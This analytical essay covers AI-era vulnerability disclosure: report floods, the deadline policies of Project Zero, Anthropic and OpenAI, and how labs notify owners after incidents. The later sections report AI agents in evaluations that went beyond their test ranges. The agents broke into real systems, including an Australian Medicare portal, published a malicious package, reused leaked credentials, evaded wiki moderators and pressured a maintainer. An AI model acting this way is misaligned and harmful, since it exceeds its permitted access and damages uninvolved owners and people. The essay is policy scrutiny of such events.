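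*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for an October talk, puts the time needed to assess each issue at between hours and days, with higher-quality reports taking longer. A maintainer can dismiss an obvious fake quickly, but has to think about a convincing report of a bug that may or may not be a security problem. Stenberg considers AI very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging which ones are security problems. He notes that the reports rarely contain fixes, although writing the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

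Other projects describe the same change. The OpenSSL team, whose software many programs use to encrypt connections, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, wrote of a "seemingly unending deluge" in a message quoted in Walton (2026), *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

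Duplicate reports waste some of that capacity. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May that people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, and that the kernel's security list had become almost unmanageable. He asked finders to understand the bug and write a patch before reporting, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

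*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which many maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their main concern. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins fears that shorter deadlines will make this worse. "Eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up," he warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. If he is right, a deadline could leave users exposed to a publicly known flaw that nobody is left to fix.

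Natalie Silvanovich, an engineer at Project Zero, has some evidence against this. She replied that volunteer-run projects had fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31. However, Project Zero reports only serious bugs with a demonstrated effect on security. Its record shows that volunteers can fix serious flaws within a month when the reports are good, but not that they could do the same for thousands of reports of mixed quality.

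Anthropic reported in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took an average of two weeks to patch, though that presumably counts only bugs that had been patched. Together with Stenberg's account, this suggests that fixes are often quick once a maintainer gets to them, and that most of the delay comes from assessing reports and waiting in the queue. If so, fewer and better reports would help maintainers more than extra months before publication.

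Letting maintainers set the pace can speed up publication, because some want to publish sooner than the finder had planned. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-management program HAProxy, wrote that he and others were gradually abandoning embargoes for flaws that widely available tools can find, because somebody else may publish the same flaw the next day.

### Ways to reduce the load

Laboratories can control how many reports they send and how much work each one creates. Anthropic, for example, promises to send reports at a pace agreed with maintainers. Its 5,087 reports average between seven and eight per project, which may be manageable, but a few projects could have far more. While a laboratory holds reports back, it knows about flaws that the maintainer doesn't.

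Anthropic's promise of human review has large exceptions in practice. It sent most of its reports without the outside firms' check. In May it called such reports "unvetted" and said it sent them at maintainers' request. Its November dashboard lists such requests as only one reason for sending findings directly, and doesn't show how many of the 3,225 reports maintainers had asked for.

A maintainer who asks for raw findings accepts the work of sorting them. Anthropic offers such findings through OSS Scanner, which regularly scans important open-source projects for free if they apply. Its shorter deadlines won't cover findings that no human has reviewed. This seems fair, since a maintainer should not face a publication date for a bug that may not exist.

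In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft filtered thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. GitHub also now requires people who report flaws in its own products to validate what an AI tool has found and include a working proof of concept. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped taking new reports for its open-source software bounty programme after a rise in invalid ones, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

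Torvalds asked for candidate patches, and Anthropic includes them where it can. It labels where each patch came from and offers to help turn it into a finished fix. This should save maintainers some time, though perhaps less than it seems. If Stenberg is right that assessing a flaw takes longer than fixing it, a patch saves work only on the shorter part of the job, and the maintainer still has to check that it breaks nothing.

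Companies are also offering maintainers money and free tools. Eligible maintainers can get six free months of Anthropic's Claude Ultra subscription. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that will help maintainers sort reports. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* promises $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding for training and expertise, and improvements to GitHub's private reporting tools. Over about two months in the summer of 2026, at least five new industry projects and coalitions announced plans to help.

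Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, doubts that grants alone will help overworked security teams and wants practical help with sorting and processing reports, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that efforts to secure open-source software by finding flaws are likely to fail if they ignore projects' ability to respond. Credits and subscriptions can speed up the work, but they don't supply people who know the code well enough to approve a fix.

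### The risk of delay

The main objection to open-ended timelines is that a vendor can use them to put off a fix. Security work costs money and rarely brings in new customers, and an undisclosed flaw does no visible harm to the vendor's reputation. Project Zero adopted deadlines to stop such delays.

OpenAI replies that it keeps the right to publish. A vendor that does nothing can't count on OpenAI's silence, because a lack of diligence is one of the listed grounds for publishing. But the policy doesn't define diligence or set a date on which OpenAI must check for it. Unlike a vendor under a 90-day deadline, a vendor under this policy has to guess when its time will run out, and it may reasonably assume that a laboratory that is also its customer will be patient.

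JFrog, itself a vendor, argues that vendors must react immediately. When it announced the Artifactory fixes, it said that a zero-day that a model finds and a vendor "sits on" for weeks is "a gift to attackers". It didn't call for deadlines, and presented fast repair as something that responsible vendors do on their own. Part of the case for flexibility is that even a vendor that is working hard may need weeks, and JFrog's own main fixes took up to 21 days.

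The Artifactory case is weak evidence that flexibility works in general, because JFrog had a customer helping it with the patches and faced far more public attention than most vendors do.

Vendors that control the timing can delay the warning as well as the patch. JFrog published CVE-2026-65618 almost six months after fixing the flaw.

Fixed deadlines don't always prevent this kind of delay. In June, Garrity found ten entries in Anthropic's records that had passed its 90-day limit without publication. In November, with thousands of reports outstanding, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after the limit, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

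Garrity could spot the overdue entries because Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings. Each entry begins as a hash, a short code calculated from the full description of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but readers can later check that the two match. Anthropic adds the discovery date and severity ratings after it reports the flaw, and names the project only when the disclosure period ends.

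OpenAI could publish a similar ledger without giving up its open-ended timelines. Its policy already requires a programme manager to keep records of disclosures, but doesn't commit the company to publishing them. With a ledger, outsiders could see how many flaws had gone unfixed for six months without learning which products contained them. Vendors and maintainers would still set the pace, but OpenAI would have to explain why it was still waiting for fixes.

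## The case for fixed public deadlines

Supporters of fixed deadlines want vendors to know when a vulnerability will be made public, which OpenAI's open-ended policy leaves them to guess. The finder names a publication date when it sends the report and keeps to it whether or not a fix exists. The vendor's security team can then use the date to get engineers assigned to the fix, because managers know when customers will find out.

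A fixed deadline also guards against favouritism. A laboratory that negotiates each case may be patient with a supplier it depends on and strict with a rival. If every vendor has the same deadline, none can get extra time by being an important customer or by arguing well.

Users also have an interest in the date. During an embargo they can't defend themselves against a flaw they don't know about, although an attacker may have found it independently. Once the details are public, a company can switch off the affected feature, take the server off the internet or look for signs of a break-in. Google Project Zero accepts that vendors could take their time if only they and the reporter knew about a flaw, but says it has growing evidence that attackers find the same flaws.

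Two prominent finders shortened their deadlines in November 2026, Project Zero on the 13th and Anthropic on the 16th.

### Project Zero's new rule

Project Zero now publishes the technical details of a flaw a set number of days after reporting it, even if the vendor has released nothing. It calls the policy "Full X", where X is the number of days, according to Help Net Security. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

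Project Zero has abolished two delays to publication that its previous rule allowed. A vendor that released a fix within 90 days got another 30 days before Project Zero published the details, so that users had time to install it. A vendor that was nearly finished on day 90 could ask for a 14-day grace period.

For now, Full 90 is better for fast vendors than the old rule. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which sets out the old rule, gives the example of a vendor that releases a fix on day 47, with publication on day 77. Under Full 90, the details come out on day 90, so users get 43 days to install the fix instead of 30. The two rules give the same result for a fix on day 60, but a fix on day 83 leaves users only a week under Full 90. Once the deadline falls to 30 days, a fix on day 29 will leave users one day.

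Project Zero's reasons all concern large language models. Attackers who use them can find and exploit flaws faster, and several people are more likely to find the same flaw during an embargo. Google's bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to Google's *Expanding Transparency*. Models also help attackers turn a released patch into a working exploit. Project Zero now assumes that this takes no time, though it admits the assumption is imperfect. On that assumption, withholding details for 30 days after a patch protects nobody and may give users false confidence.

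The remaining reason is administrative. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. It often argued with vendors over whether a bug counted as fixed, and expects to do so more as vendors try temporary measures such as disabling part of a program. The team will still record whether a fix exists, but this won't affect the publication date.

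Three exceptions remain. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting fall under a separate Google policy with a 7-day deadline. Project Zero may publish early if somebody else has already published the details or if the vendor asks it to. The team says it will still occasionally allow extra time for hardware, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

Project Zero's deadline does not depend on a bug's severity. The team says it reports only serious bugs anyway, and that severity affects how much harm a bug can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is a good answer to a vendor who wants more time because a bug is minor, but it is less convincing as a general principle, because publishing a severe bug without a fix also does more harm than publishing a minor one.

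### Anthropic's new rule

Anthropic gave similar reasons in its announcement. Its old 90-day limit was based on the assumptions that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. "Neither assumption holds today," the company wrote, as quoted by ITPro. The new limits apply to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027.

Under its revised policy, Anthropic aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45. The limit is 7 days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A vendor that is making progress can ask for another 14 days, or another 7 if the flaw is already being exploited. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator, and the original publication date still stands.

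Anthropic also generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. In June, Garrity noted that the earlier policy seemed to contradict itself, since it committed Anthropic both to sharing details once a patch was out and to waiting. The new policy retains both commitments, with shorter times. Anthropic may mean that it will publish a summary with the patch and the full details later, but vendors shouldn't have to work that out.

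Anthropic uses severity to set the disclosure date, unlike Project Zero. This makes sense for a company that reports many minor bugs. But Anthropic generally defers to maintainers on severity, so a maintainer who persuades it that a "high" bug is "medium" gets 15 more days.

The policy excludes findings that no human has reviewed, a gap that matters for AI findings. If outside firms keep checking only 37% of Anthropic's reports and its own staff don't review the rest, the new deadlines will cover fewer than half of them.

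The policy also covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has permission to test it. If a model happens to find a flaw in another company's commercial product during an evaluation, Anthropic may therefore not have promised a date for disclosing it.

Anthropic will also agree a timetable with vendors for flaws in critical infrastructure or flaws that require changes to a technical standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and it may adjust any deadline in extenuating circumstances.

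### The same flaw under three policies

Suppose a laboratory reports a high-severity flaw on 4 January 2027 and the vendor doesn't fix it. The table compares what would happen under each organisation's policy.

| Situation | Anthropic | Google Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 3 February | 4 April | No date |
| No fix, but the vendor is making progress and asks for more time | 17 February | 4 April | No date |
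| No fix, and the flaw is of medium severity | 18 February | 4 April | No date |
| The vendor releases a patch on 24 January | Full details around 23 February | 4 April | Normally when the vendor agrees |
| Attackers are exploiting the flaw | 11 January, or 18 January with an extension | 11 January | May publish without consent, but no date |

Project Zero's date is based on the assumption that a flaw keeps the deadline in force on the day it was reported. A flaw reported on 2 February, after the change to the 60-day rule, would then become public on 3 April, a day before the January flaw, even though the vendor had known about the January flaw for four weeks longer. If Project Zero instead applied the 60-day rule to reports already open, the January flaw would become public on 5 March.

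The two deadlines are 60 days apart for an ordinary flaw but the same for one that is being actively exploited, so whether a flaw counts as exploited can matter more than whose policy applies. For example, JFrog's main release for the Artifactory token flaw came 21 days after OpenAI's report. A 30-day deadline would have changed nothing for customers, but a 7-day deadline would have expired two weeks before the release.

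### How often vendors met the 90-day date

Project Zero has the longest record of enforcing deadlines, with good results. From February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 during a grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a fix.

Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publishes the names of the vendor and the product, along with the deadline, within about a week of reporting a flaw. One aim was to help companies that build other firms' code into their own products, since a fix by the original vendor doesn't protect users until those companies ship it too.

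Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the team's 2026 reports and how long each took to close. By 3 November, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of them. Vendors had closed 37 by the deadline and another three within 11 days after it, and six were still open.

| Reports | Total | Within 90 days | Up to 14 days late | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
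| 2026, deadline passed by 3 November | 46 | 37 (80%) | 3 (7%) | 6 (13%) |

The 2026 row is a small sample, and "closed" can also mean that the vendor decided not to fix the bug. One of the six open reports, about a Samsung product, was only two days overdue. The other five were about Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the oldest dated from 17 March. Google's researchers evidently don't hide their employer's delays, but Google still didn't fix those flaws by the deadline.

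It is harder to show that the deadlines caused the good results. Before setting deadlines, Google often waited more than six months for a fix. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are before-and-after comparisons by the team that designed the policy, and vendors may have had other reasons to improve. Still, the drop from more than six months to less than three is large, and vendors had a strong incentive to avoid being named.

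A trial in 2020 was less encouraging. Willis (2021) compares the trial's rule, Full 90, with the 90+30 rule that replaced it. Under Full 90, Project Zero published on day 90 even if the vendor had released a fix much earlier. This was meant to give vendors more time for thorough work and users more time to install the fix. The team saw no significant change in how long vendors took to develop patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google to Delay Publishing Vulnerability Details for 30 Days*. Vendors also remained worried that details would appear before most users had installed the patch.

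Project Zero has now returned to a similar rule. The trial suggests that the first stage of the new policy won't do much to speed up fixes, and that any improvement will have to come from the cuts to 60 and 30 days. It doesn't show that a shorter deadline would fail, because the limit stayed at 90 days throughout.

### Whether vendors can meet a shorter one

Of the 46 reports from 2026 whose deadline had passed, vendors closed only 21 within 60 days and 15 within 30. At that pace, Project Zero would publish about two-thirds of such flaws before a fix existed once the limit falls to 30 days. Vendors will probably work faster than that, since they had a 90-day limit and no reason to finish in 30, but they would have to speed up a great deal to meet the new limit.

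Many of the delays appear to come from release schedules. Oracle closed five reports about its VirtualBox software on the same day, 36 days after receiving them. Apple closed eight on 26 October and Samsung closed five on 6 October. A vendor that saves its fixes for a regular release may have finished some of them weeks earlier. If so, it could meet a shorter deadline by releasing more often, though its customers would have to install updates more often. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations patching monthly will now be slower than disclosure.

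Volunteer projects did better than most companies in the same table. Natalie Silvanovich said that volunteers fixed all but one of her team's 2026 bugs in under 30 days. Her statement appears to be based on about ten reports, mostly in the Linux kernel and the FreeType font library. FreeType's maintainers closed all four reports they received within four days.

GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, set a 30-day disclosure deadline for reports received from 1 August 2026. Michael Catanzaro, its security coordinator, had found that maintainers either fixed a flaw within one to three weeks or hadn't fixed it by day 90, according to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days*. If other projects behave the same way, the last 60 days of a 90-day embargo protect hardly anyone. This is some of the best evidence for a shorter deadline because it comes from the people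 who have to meet it.

### What vendors fear

Before setting its schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They worried most that a sudden switch to a 30-day deadline would reveal unfixed bugs to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. Partly in response, Project Zero shortened the deadline in stages.

Vendors have good reason to fear having to put Project Zero's bugs ahead of more severe ones. Before its latest policy change, Project Zero acknowledged that some vendors had put its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline, so faster fixes for its bugs may have meant slower fixes for other people's. Project Zero argues that more finders should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to hire enough people and rank bugs by impact. That could work at a large company, but if every report in a small team's queue is due in 30 days,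 the deadlines no longer help the team decide what to fix first.

VulnCheck has already counted 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Josh Bressers, who directs coordinated disclosure, told ITPro that security teams are well past the point where they can simply patch faster. Milenkovic thinks the vendors' objection is fair but that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

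Microsoft made a similar objection years ago, when Google disclosed a flaw on its announced date against Microsoft's wishes. In a post quoted by eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, Microsoft security manager Chris Betz wrote that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'" and that customers might be the ones to suffer. Project Zero later said it introduced the grace period for cases in which a vendor's monthly release was due two days after the deadline. In such cases, flaws will now be published at the deadline again.

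Project Zero's own arguments are also in tension with each other. It defends publishing unfixed flaws on the grounds that attackers must still do work to exploit them, and that only a handful are published. But it now assumes that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit immediately. Attackers usually learn more from a technical report than from a patch, so publishing an unfixed flaw must have become more dangerous too. And unless vendors fix flaws faster, far more than a handful will be published unfixed.

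Language models therefore make it riskier to keep a flaw secret, because attackers are more likely to find it, and riskier to publish it, because attackers can use it sooner. A 30-day deadline is better for users only if it gets enough flaws fixed early to outweigh the harm from those that become public without a fix. Project Zero can at least check this, because it is shortening its deadline in stages. If most vendors are still missing the 60-day limit in late 2027, it will have good reason to postpone the next cut.

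### When the finder misses its own deadline

A deadline works because the vendor believes the finder will publish. Project Zero has earned that belief by extending its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases as of July 2025. But four of those ten involved flaws under active exploitation, and three of the four stayed unpublished for around 100 days instead of 7. Even a strict finder can extend a very short deadline while attacks are under way.

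Anthropic's record is weaker. In June, Garrity counted ten overdue findings and another 168 due to reach the 90-day limit within 30 days. At the time, Anthropic's public ledger had listed the same 27 fixed findings since its launch nearly three weeks earlier. Garrity thought the following month would show whether Anthropic meant to follow its policy.

It didn't fully follow it. In November it extended the deadline for overdue high- and critical-severity flaws by 30 days, and it plans to publish those still unfixed from 1 January 2027, according to IT之家's *AI 找漏洞太快*, a Chinese news report on the announcement.

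Anthropic may have been right not to publish everything on time. Hundreds of the vulnerabilities it had reported by May still had no known patch in November, and publishing them all on schedule could have exposed many users of volunteer-run software at once. But if so, a 90-day limit was too strict for the number of reports Anthropic was sending, and it has now replaced that limit with a 30-day one. It promises to keep sending guidance and candidate patches, but these were already available under the old limit.

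A deadline that the finder doesn't keep can be worse than none. Vendors who rushed to meet it gain nothing over those who waited, and next time they may wait too. Customers may also believe that the finder will warn them about any flaw older than 90 days, when it is keeping some of those flaws secret. OpenAI's policy at least doesn't give customers that impression.

Anthropic could repair some of the damage by publishing how many findings are overdue. The headline figures on its dashboard include candidates, reports and patches, but not overdue findings. Project Zero lists overdue flaws separately, with the vendor and product of each, so anyone can check whether it is enforcing its rule.

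Somebody also has to enforce the deadlines. At GNOME, Catanzaro tracked reports, requested CVEs and published flaws when their deadlines passed. He planned to stop taking new cases on 1 November 2026, three months after the 30-day limit took effect, and GNOME had nobody to replace him when it announced the change. Anthropic has far more money, but also thousands of reports to track. The first of its new 30-day deadlines could expire on 31 January 2027.

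## The case for treating a flaw exploited in a test as a security incident

A publication deadline does little to help an organisation whose system an AI agent has already entered. Its staff need to know what the agent read, changed or copied, and they can't wait 30 days to find out. Australian officials have argued that such an organisation should be told much sooner and more directly than an ordinary bug report allows, and OpenAI itself has argued the same since October.

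The strongest version of the argument is that a laboratory should warn a system's owner on the day it learns that its agent got in. The laboratory should reach somebody who can act, hand over its logs and a list of what the agent touched, and help with the repair. It should do this before it understands why the agent attacked, because the owner's most urgent decisions, such as whether to replace stolen passwords or disconnect a server, don't depend on the cause.

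The laboratory usually has better evidence than the owner. It can keep every command its agent sent, and often the model's written reasoning, while the owner sees only requests from an unfamiliar address. Many owners don't notice even those. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models entered the systems of three organisations, and that the two Anthropic managed to reach had detected nothing.

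Ordinary bug reporting also depends on a vendor being able to write a patch. Anthropic's models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and pages that required no login. No vendor can patch a customer's weak password, so a deadline for releasing a fix is of little use. Only the system's owner can act, and the owner may never learn of the weakness if the laboratory stays silent.

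### The Medicare email

OpenAI's handling of a break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows what can go wrong when a laboratory reports an intrusion as a bug. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

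OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email was quite good as a bug report. OpenAI described the flaw, the internal files the model had read and a small test file it had created on the server. It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

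Services Australia handled the email like any other tip. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing whether the flaw was real the following Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator didn't hear about the break-in until nine days after the email arrived.

The government was partly to blame for the delay after the email. It had also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But OpenAI had better ways to reach the government than a public inbox. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal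 penalties*.

Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to give notice and did so in an unacceptable way, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jo Briskey, who chairs the parliamentary committee on AI, called the incident "utterly unacceptable" at a hearing on 6 October.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, largely agreed with them. He told the committee that staff had wanted more facts before speaking to anyone, and that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. He said his colleagues saw "a technical situation" and looked for technical people to contact, KBC reports in *OpenAI admits response to Australian government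 hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon had reason to sound contrite in front of legislators, but his explanation fits the email OpenAI sent.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, wants more than a fast warning. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, she proposes that laboratories regularly update the government on their tests, and that those tests examine the methods agents use as well as the results.

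The journalist Forlini (2026) argues in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that a complete picture of such an attack requires details from the laboratory. She points out that Hugging Face's report mentioned only an unnamed package proxy until OpenAI identified it as Artifactory. This example is weaker than it looks, because Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and may have chosen to leave it out. The Medicare case supports her better, because Services Australia had found nothing.

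### Other cases from 2026 and their dates

The table leaves out the break-ins at Artifactory and Hugging Face. "Laboratory aware" is the date on which the company that made the model knew about the event.

| Case | Event | Laboratory aware | Notice to owner | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached by 30 July) | 30 July |
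| Anthropic's malicious package runs on 15 systems | Unknown | 24 July | 27 July for one owner, if reached; unknown for the other 14 systems | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| OpenAI's agents post on a German wiki | By June | Unknown | Unknown | By 7 September |
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
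| OpenAI's agents enter accounts on four services | July | By 28 July | Unknown | 28 July |
| OpenAI's model attacks a real website during a test at Irregular | Unknown | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Models go beyond a test range at the UK AI Security Institute | 25 to 28 July | 3 August | Unknown | 4 August |
| Meta's models hack real systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August |
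| OpenAI reports a further hack to New South Wales | Unknown | Unknown | Within 48 hours, in the week before 6 October | By 6 October |

Only the Medicare case and Anthropic's three break-ins have a date in every column. The Medicare event happened on 18 June in universal time, 84 days before OpenAI told the government on 10 September. That count mixes two time zones, and the gap was just under 83 days in Australian time. OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least 29 of those days, which are the hardest to excuse.

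Anthropic appears much faster when measured from the day it became aware, but it could have looked sooner. It began reviewing old test records on Thursday 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It had identified all three break-ins by Friday and sent its notices on Monday. But the earliest incident dates from April, so if Anthropic reached the affected owner on 27 July, at least 88 days had passed, longer than in the Medicare case.

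Anthropic's package shows how hard it can be to identify everyone affected. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner. The model obtained credentials from the scanner and used them to go further into the company's systems. That company is among the three organisations in the first row.

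Anthropic also gave the PyPI team technical indicators of the attack. Its account doesn't mention any contact with the owners of the other 14 systems. Those owners may be difficult to trace, but they have the same need as the PyPI team to check their machines. AI Incident Database (2026) lists the case under 30 July, the date of Anthropic's announcement, as a fallback for the event date.

The test at Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for several laboratories, raises the question of who should notify the owner of a hacked site. OpenAI (2026) explains that the test's fictional target shared a name with a real website, which its model then broke into. Anthropic describes the same coincidence in one of its own cases at Irregular. Neither company has identified the site, but their models may have attacked the same one. If so, a joint notice would serve the owner better than separate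 emails that each describe part of the attack.

When OpenAI announced on 28 July that its agents had entered accounts on four services, it promised to "notify service owners directly", as Forlini reported. The public may therefore have learned that there were more victims before some of those owners heard from OpenAI.

The German wiki case may not involve an exploited flaw, because it isn't clear that the agents broke into anything, but the wiki's moderators still had to clean up after them. When the moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted a workaround on a backup page, according to Fortune (2026). The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The outside researchers who reported the episode inferred that OpenAI's staff had probably found out and shut the agents down. If so, OpenAI knew which site to contact and apparently chose not to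 disclose what had happened.

Much less is public about Google and Meta. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, a Russian-language news report, says that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and that Google is at least the fourth major developer to admit such a case this year. Axios lists Meta among the labs whose models hacked real systems during testing. Without dates, outsiders cannot judge whether Google and Meta warned the systems' owners promptly.

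### When the injured party is one person

In a case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, an agent put pressure on an open-source maintainer. AISI's findings cover 122 runs. People who discuss vulnerability notices usually assume that the recipient is a company or agency with a security team, but a maintainer may have only an email inbox and some free evenings to handle reports.

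A person in that position first needs to know that the messages came from an AI agent being tested. They can then ignore the agent's requests and recheck anything they accepted from it. Several thousand lines of logs would be of little use to them. The laboratory or the tester would have to go through the logs and explain in plain words what to check or undo, and should probably also apologise.

AISI ran the test on models made by other organisations. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in an evaluation that began on 25 July, and that two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and the rest involved another laboratory's. Neither of the two events that OpenAI describes concerned the maintainer.

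AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, but it didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. If outside organisations had relied on the model's developer to warn them, they would have lost six days before the developer knew about the activity. Whoever holds the logs should send the first warning, and the developer can add to it later.

### Does a test count as active exploitation?

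Google Project Zero and Anthropic both set a 7-day limit for flaws that are being actively exploited. Neither limit clearly covers a flaw that only the finder's own agent has exploited.

The seven-day deadline for disclosing actively exploited flaws can be read as not covering an AI agent's use of a flaw during a test. That deadline is short because attackers are already harming users, who may need the details to defend themselves even without a patch. When a laboratory stops the test, its agent stops using the flaw, and as far as anyone knows, no attacker knows about it. Publishing after seven days could then give attackers their first chance to use it.

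Incentives are also a problem. OpenAI's disclosure policy allows it to publish without a vendor's consent if there is credible evidence of active exploitation. If its own tests could supply that evidence, an attack by its models on a vendor's product would give OpenAI more power over that vendor, and the vendor could reasonably object.

The argument for treating the flaw as a security incident is that the exploit worked against a real system. The laboratory's logs record what an outsider did to that system, rather than the hypothetical attack that a researcher's report normally describes.

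The exploit may also have escaped the laboratory's control. From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents kept credentials and attack code in an account on another company's storage service, where some files were publicly accessible. OpenAI acknowledges in its incident report that the agents also sent results through public text-sharing sites and published some in public Hugging Face repositories. OpenAI began removing the files on the storage service only after the alert of 19 July. A criminal who found a working exploit in such a place would not need to rediscover the flaw.

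Agents have already reused material that earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code for forging logins in OpenAI's Artifactory cache, and used them to regain administrator access. In AISI's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. Both cases involved AI models under test, and neither is evidence that criminals obtained any of this material. But they show that material left by a test can remain usable after the agent that left it has stopped.

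Both readings have some merit because the term "active exploitation" is used to decide both when to warn the owner and when to publish the technical details, and laboratories could separate these decisions. The owner needs a warning whenever an agent has gained access to its systems, whatever the agent's motives. Publishing the details is more dangerous, and the 7-day limit for publication makes most sense if outsiders could have reached the exploit or the credentials it produced. A laboratory that wants the longer deadline should have to show that it has searched for copies of both and removed them. If it can't say where its agent left copies, it should assume that somebody else has found them.

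### What starts the clock

A 7-day limit on disclosure can still allow months of delay if the 7 days start too late. The next table applies a 7-day limit to the Medicare case, using Australian dates.

| The clock starts when | Start | Seven days later |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | 26 June |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in | 12 August at the latest | 19 August |
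| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 17 September |
| Services Australia opens the email | 11 September | 18 September |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 22 September |

Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after the limit would have expired whichever start date was used. But the earliest and latest deadlines are 88 days apart. The usual disclosure rules would start the count at the email, which leaves out nearly all the time during which the owner knew nothing.

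Counting the notification deadline from the break-in would be fairest to the owner, but a laboratory can't report a break-in it hasn't detected. Counting from when the laboratory fully understands the event is worse, because the laboratory then controls the date. It could spend a month confirming details, as OpenAI did, and still meet the deadline.

The deadline for the warning should instead run from when an employee first has good reason to think that an agent entered an outside system, or a monitoring system first detects good evidence of it. A laboratory could still delay looking, so it would also need to check its records within a set time after each test and publish both the date of the event and the date it found out. Outsiders could then see whether a laboratory that gave a prompt warning after discovering an event had taken months to discover it.

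An unanswered message also shouldn't count as notice. OpenAI's email sat unopened for almost 36 hours, and Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations three days after sending its notices. The laboratory should keep calling, and if that fails it can go through a coordinator. The countdown to publication can reasonably start once the person who must repair the flaw has a usable report.

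### The objections

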